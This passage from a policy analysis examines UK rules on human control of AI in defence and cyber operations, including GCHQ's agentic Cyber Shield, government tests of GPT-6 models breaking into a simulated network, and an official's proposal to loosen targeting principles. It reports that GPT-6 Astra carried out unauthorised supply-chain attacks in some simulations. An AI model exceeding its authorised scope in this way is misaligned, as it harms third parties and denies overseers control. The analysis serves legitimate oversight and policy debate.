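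For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement". A person might supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits in advance. For example, a captain might authorise the ship's guns to fire on anything that approaches above a certain speed, from a certain direction, during the next hour. In the ministry's view, the captain could still be exercising control even though nobody approves each shot. Like GCHQ's firewall, the guns are defensive and have to be fast, but the ministry's rule is not limited to defensive weapons.

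The ministry says that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable", and it prefers teams of people and machines by default. The main risks it lists include unpredictable behaviour and a "responsibility gap" between systems that take decisions and the commanders who answer for them. But it refuses to rule out ideas at the design stage, and it decides the right form of human control case by case. The policy therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "appropriate". In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked in a written question how the government would elaborate on the wording so that officers had practical guidance. According to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Baroness Goldie answered that officials and military colleagues were exploring processes for delivering the policy.

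Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022) predicts that AI will be closely supervised at first, in low-risk work such as logistics, and less so as the technology advances and moves into weapons. The campaign group gave little evidence for this, but the Ministry of Defence's wording would allow it, because setting limits in advance already counts as a form of control.

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, followed in November 2024 with more detailed rules. They apply to all defence projects that include AI and put into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry now speaks of "meaningful human control", which it says people exercise through context-appropriate involvement, so this stricter-sounding phrase does not by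 itself require anyone to watch a system as it runs.

The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. Compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that developers could find an acceptable way to deliver them. By that reasoning, an AI tool would not be ruled out merely because it was designed for offensive cyber operations.

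In 2024 the ministry described much of JSP 936 as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. UK Defence Journal reports that each of the ministry's major organisations has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance and make sure staff can escalate concerns. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) records ten meetings of its AI ethics panel, which reviews draft policy and real cases. These appointments and meetings do not show that anyone has stopped or changed a system.

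The NCF belongs to both organisations, so it is not obvious whose approach to AI it would follow. If its developers built a tool that selected targets, an analyst would have to review each selection under the broad version of GCHQ's 2021 rule. The ministry's policy could allow a commander to set limits and let the tool run within them.

### From firewalls to agents

By 2026 GCHQ wanted AI to do much more cyber defence by itself. In her lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May, Keast-Butler announced a blueprint for a national defence capability that would build agentic AI into "machine speed cyber defence". Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, had already announced plans for a "national cyber shield" in April. On 7 July (SecurityWeek, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, set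 out the plan in more detail under the name Cyber Shield.

The plan pairs "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses as an attacker would, with "blue" agents, which defend them. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) explains that the agents would find and deal with weaknesses "without necessarily needing human intervention", within limits set by the systems' owners, government bodies or regulators. The NCSC wants users to be confident that the agents can safely make "significant real-time changes". In 2021 GCHQ defended software that blocks suspicious traffic. A blue agent might instead alter a vulnerable program on a hospital's network, where a mistake could do far more harm than a blocked connection. GCHQ still cites the need for speed, but now uses it to justify giving software much more authority.

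Much of Cyber Shield does not exist yet. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the UK already has some automated scanning of British networks but no fully autonomous repair, and that some functions will need significant research. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported a five-year target in May, but the NCSC gave no timeline in July. Some security companies doubt that the agents would address the right problem. A director at Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would prevent many essential organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that much of what lets attackers in, such as weak passwords and bad configuration, is not a technical flaw that an AI agent would flag.

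The red agents would need some of the same skills as an offensive operator, but they would work on networks whose owners had agreed to the probing. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. The maxim fits criminals better than it fits the NCF, because better software would not by itself get the NCF a minister's authorisation.

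Keast-Butler discussed offence in her lecture, saying that GCHQ delivers "high-impact cyber operations" as part of the NCF, but she did not mention AI in that passage. According to ThePrint's text, her examples of how GCHQ uses frontier AI in its operations were enhancing algorithms, translating foreign languages and finding "needles in haystacks". An analyst could use AI for all of these within the 2021 model of augmented intelligence. GCHQ did not state in the 2021 paper or the lecture whether it would let AI carry out an offensive operation.

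## Could operations run by AI meet the three principles?

Before April 2026, no publicly released AI model had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in tests by the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models. On 1 December the Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network. The same day, the National Cyber Security Centre published Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written for defenders. The National Cyber Force (NCF) has not said whether it uses such models, but one that could break into a network unaided would have obvious uses for it.

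### What the December test measured

The simulated network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers planted no way in, although they had planted one in an earlier test. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026)). The Institute had spent five months building the network, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027 (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

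The Institute switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. This matters less for the NCF than for the public, since one British government body has already obtained a model without them. Other limits matter more, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several: no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended. The Institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", while KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC warned against treating them as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

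Breaking in is also only the first part of an offensive operation. The test did not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect attacks by these models. That would be a serious drawback for a force that wants its targets to blame a software fault.

### Who answers for an agent's choice?

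Using an AI agent does not formally change who is accountable, because the same two ministers answer for the NCF whatever tools it uses. But the people who approve an operation may not be able to know what they are approving.

The NCF's practice of finalising authorisations late helps only if the tools do not change afterwards. But the Institute found that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", which included building and repairing their own tools. An agent that did this during an operation could use a tool that did not exist when the minister signed and that no engineer or lawyer had examined. The NCF could forbid its agents to write tools, but would then lose some of what made these models effective. It could instead have a person check each new tool, which would take time.

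Inspectors would also struggle to review an agent's decisions afterwards. A log can record every command the agent issued, but GCHQ admitted in 2021 that people cannot always work out why a model produced a particular output. Inspectors might do better to examine whether the people who set the agent's limits had good grounds to expect it to keep to them. That would be a workable form of accountability if the NCF kept its test results and let inspectors see them.

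### Can planners foresee what it will do?

An agent that reaches its goal every time may still be unpredictable in how long it takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time. That spread is a problem for an operation that has to take effect at a particular moment, although planners could send the agent in early and have a person trigger the effect.

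Targeting is harder to control. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, yet it made unauthorised attacks. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of the simulations. The testers had again turned off protections designed to block such activity, so the figure does not predict how often a well-controlled agent would make such attacks. It does suggest that telling an agent its limits is not enough. Planners could also block the agent's connections to any address outside an approved list, but only if they know the addresses beforehand.

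Human hackers improvise too, and the NCF promises that its capabilities, not its staff, will be "predictable and controllable". An AI agent does the work of both a tool and an operator, so the NCF might accept some improvisation if it judged agents as it judges operators. But a commander can question an operator beforehand and discipline one who ignores an order, and there is no reliable equivalent of either for an AI model.

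### Could it judge escalation?

Calibration is probably the hardest principle to delegate to AI. An agent inside a foreign ministry's network can read files and monitor administrators, but someone has to tell it that ceasefire talks began that afternoon, and planners cannot always predict which facts will matter.

Software could still do part of the job. It can watch a network continuously and stop as soon as administrators start to investigate, a simple rule that people can test. But deciding whether a government regards the intrusion as a nuisance or as preparation for war takes political judgement. The December test offers no evidence on this, because nobody was there to react.

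AI might be more useful before an operation is launched. DW, a serving NCF official, suggests in the collection edited by MacColl and colleagues that planners could build virtual models of the people they want to influence and rehearse operations on them. That would support calibration if the models were accurate. Planners would struggle to check the accuracy of a model of a government in a crisis, since they would have few comparable crises to test it against.

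### DW's case for "proportionate"

DW's chapter, written in a personal capacity, is the most detailed public argument by anyone in the NCF for giving AI more freedom in offensive operations. DW begins by imagining three versions of 2035, which differ in whether states or companies lead in technology and in how closely people are connected to computers. In the first, companies dominate and people control devices through brain implants. In the second, China leads and exports "smart city" systems that give governments a live picture of whole countries. In the third, companies lead but the public distrusts AI after a series of scandals.

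DW concludes from each of the three that leaders will depend more on information from computers, decisions will speed up, and the UK will have less influence over international rules. It still supports the UK promoting responsible cyber operations, but argues that the current principles could leave the country "unnecessarily constrained". Its main proposal is to replace "precise" with "proportionate".

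The argument rests on the "precision paradox", a term DW takes from a study of conventional strikes. Planners work hard to hit one target accurately. If they miss, they have to develop the target again and mount another strike, so pursuing precision can cost more and spread the use of weapons further. DW argues that this matters even more in cyber operations, because within hours a defender may fix the vulnerability the attacker was relying on. AI tools that adapted and tried again could avoid much of the delay after a failed attempt.

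DW therefore proposes giving operators limits on what is proportionate and letting them use autonomous tools within them. The tools could "rapidly switch from planned targets to emerging or fleeting proportionate opportunities". DW says this would not make operations indiscriminate, but expresses doubt that British policy is ready for it. According to DW, the Ministry of Defence accepts control without live supervision only in a defensive context. But the ministry's rule is not limited to defensive weapons, so policy may be less of an obstacle than DW suggests.

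DW identifies a real problem, since a target that moves in hours will escape an approval process that takes days. But the paradox assumes that a machine can try again with little downside, and each failed attempt may show the defender something about British methods. The National Cyber Force warned in 2023 that repeated targeting sometimes serves "only to encourage the adversary to better protect itself". DW offers no figures on how often precise cyber operations fail, or why.

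DW's second proposal is that the UK reconsider where it draws the line between lawful influence and unlawful intervention. DW suggests that by 2035 operators might be able to distort almost everything a foreign leader sees, so that the leader chooses a course they would never otherwise have considered. Some lawyers would call this coercion by control, which would make it an unlawful intervention. DW points out that states already use sanctions to force changes in policy. However, the UK cannot rewrite international law by itself, and if other states accepted a looser rule, they could rely on it to target British ministers.

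### Does the change add any constraint?

In an armed conflict, a promise to be "proportionate" would add almost nothing to the NCF's legal duties. The law already forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and DW refers to this test as set out in the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. If the NCF replaced "precise" with "proportionate", it would give up a voluntary commitment in exchange for a legal duty it already has.

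Most NCF operations probably take place outside armed conflict, where the answer is less clear. Warrants for breaking into equipment to gather information already require proportionality. For disruption abroad, the minister must be satisfied that the likely consequences are reasonable, a similar but not identical test. A published promise could therefore add to the legal requirements here if the NCF explained what it would weigh. DW's own summary describes operations as "proportionate to the value of the target", a phrase that does not mention bystanders.

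Precision also differs from proportionality. Precision concerns whether an operation hits what it was meant to hit, while proportionality concerns whether the harm is worth it. Malicious software that disabled a hundred innocent machines could be proportionate if it stopped a large enough attack, but it would not be precise. In 2023 the National Cyber Force described its operations as "accountable, precise, calibrated and therefore proportionate", treating proportionality as the combined result of the three principles. DW would keep proportionality but remove precision, one of the principles meant to produce it.

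The replies in the same volume address the wider issue more than this change of wording. Conrad Prince, the former deputy head of GCHQ, says that DW regards the commitment to responsibility as a likely "severe constraint". He answers that a democracy needs this commitment for its licence to operate, and that it is the main thing separating the UK from Russia and China. This is a good argument against abandoning responsibility, but DW wants to redefine it. The argument would count against DW only if the public saw the new wording as a retreat, which it might, especially if the change came with autonomous weapons.

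Andrew Dwyer's objection applies more directly to AI. He argues that involving more people and organisations in cyber operations increases the risk that the operations will be poorly accountable, imprecise and badly calibrated, and that growing automation carries the same risk. He thinks precision and calibration take a lot of work, and that careless automation could damage the UK's standing as a responsible power. He does not say which tasks the UK should keep for people. The American strategist Emily Goldman likewise leaves open whether the principles can accommodate AI.

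### One server, then three more

Suppose a minister has approved an operation against one overseas server that carries terrorist propaganda. Before the AI agent acts, the group moves its material to three other servers. The group has two of them to itself and shares the third with a charity. What the agent may do depends on both the principle and what the minister signed.

| Situation | "Precise" | "Proportionate", in DW's sense |
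|---|---|---|
| The approval names only the first server | The agent stops and reports the move | The same |
| The approval covers any overseas server the group uses; the group has this one to itself | The agent may act once it or an officer has studied the server and confirmed that it fits | The agent may act at once if it expects the harm to be proportionate |
| The same approval; the charity shares the server | The agent may remove the group's files only if it can leave the charity's alone | The agent may disable the whole server if it judges the benefit greater than the harm to the charity |

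DW's wording would make no difference under the narrow approval, because the NCF cannot widen a minister's authorisation by changing its own principles. A minister who wants an agent to follow the material has to sign a broader authorisation, which the law already allows.

With the broader approval, the existing wording might already allow much of the speed DW wants. Planners could write a narrow description of the group's servers, have the agent check each server against it, and let the agent disable any that clearly match. One could reasonably call that precise targeting, even though nobody had listed the servers. A stricter reader would object that a quick automated check falls short of the "deep understanding" of the environment that the NCF promised.

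The new wording would make the most difference on the shared server, where a mistake would also do the most harm. The agent might see that the charity's site has only 40 visitors a day and conclude that little would be lost, without knowing that those visitors are refugees looking for a clinic. Even if the law of armed conflict applied, it would not help much, because its test covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to property, and a few days without a website might count for little under it.

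An officer would have other options, such as asking the hosting company to delete the group's files. The NCF says that it would rarely get involved where traditional responses work best, but an agent equipped only to disrupt servers could not make that request. The officer could also check which country the server was in, since that country's government might object even if the charity never noticed. Planners could keep the principle unchanged and still get most of the benefit of speed by letting the agent disable the two servers that only the group uses and requiring it to refer the shared one to a person.

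### What US Cyber Command has ruled out

US Cyber Command has given a firmer public answer than the UK. In April 2026 its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said, "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the command was testing different levels of human oversight but had ruled out fully autonomous deployment. The UK has published no equivalent statement about offensive operations.

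Novotny was speaking to a journalist, not issuing a policy, and did not define the loop. He would probably be satisfied if an officer watched the agent disable the two servers and could stop it at any moment. DW's proposal would be harder to judge, because a person would set the boundaries but DW does not say whether anyone would have to watch the tool as it moved between targets.

Novotny relied on existing military rules to address civilian harm. He said that if the command trained a model to hack a whole country, it would know "going in about hospitals, schools and so on". That works for buildings planners can list beforehand, but less well for a charity that turns out to be using a server the agent has just found.

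In October, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported that documents showed the US military trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries. This need not contradict Novotny, since an agent can choose its own steps while a person supervises it. But it makes the missing definition more important, because the command could keep Novotny's promise while giving its agents a lot of freedom.
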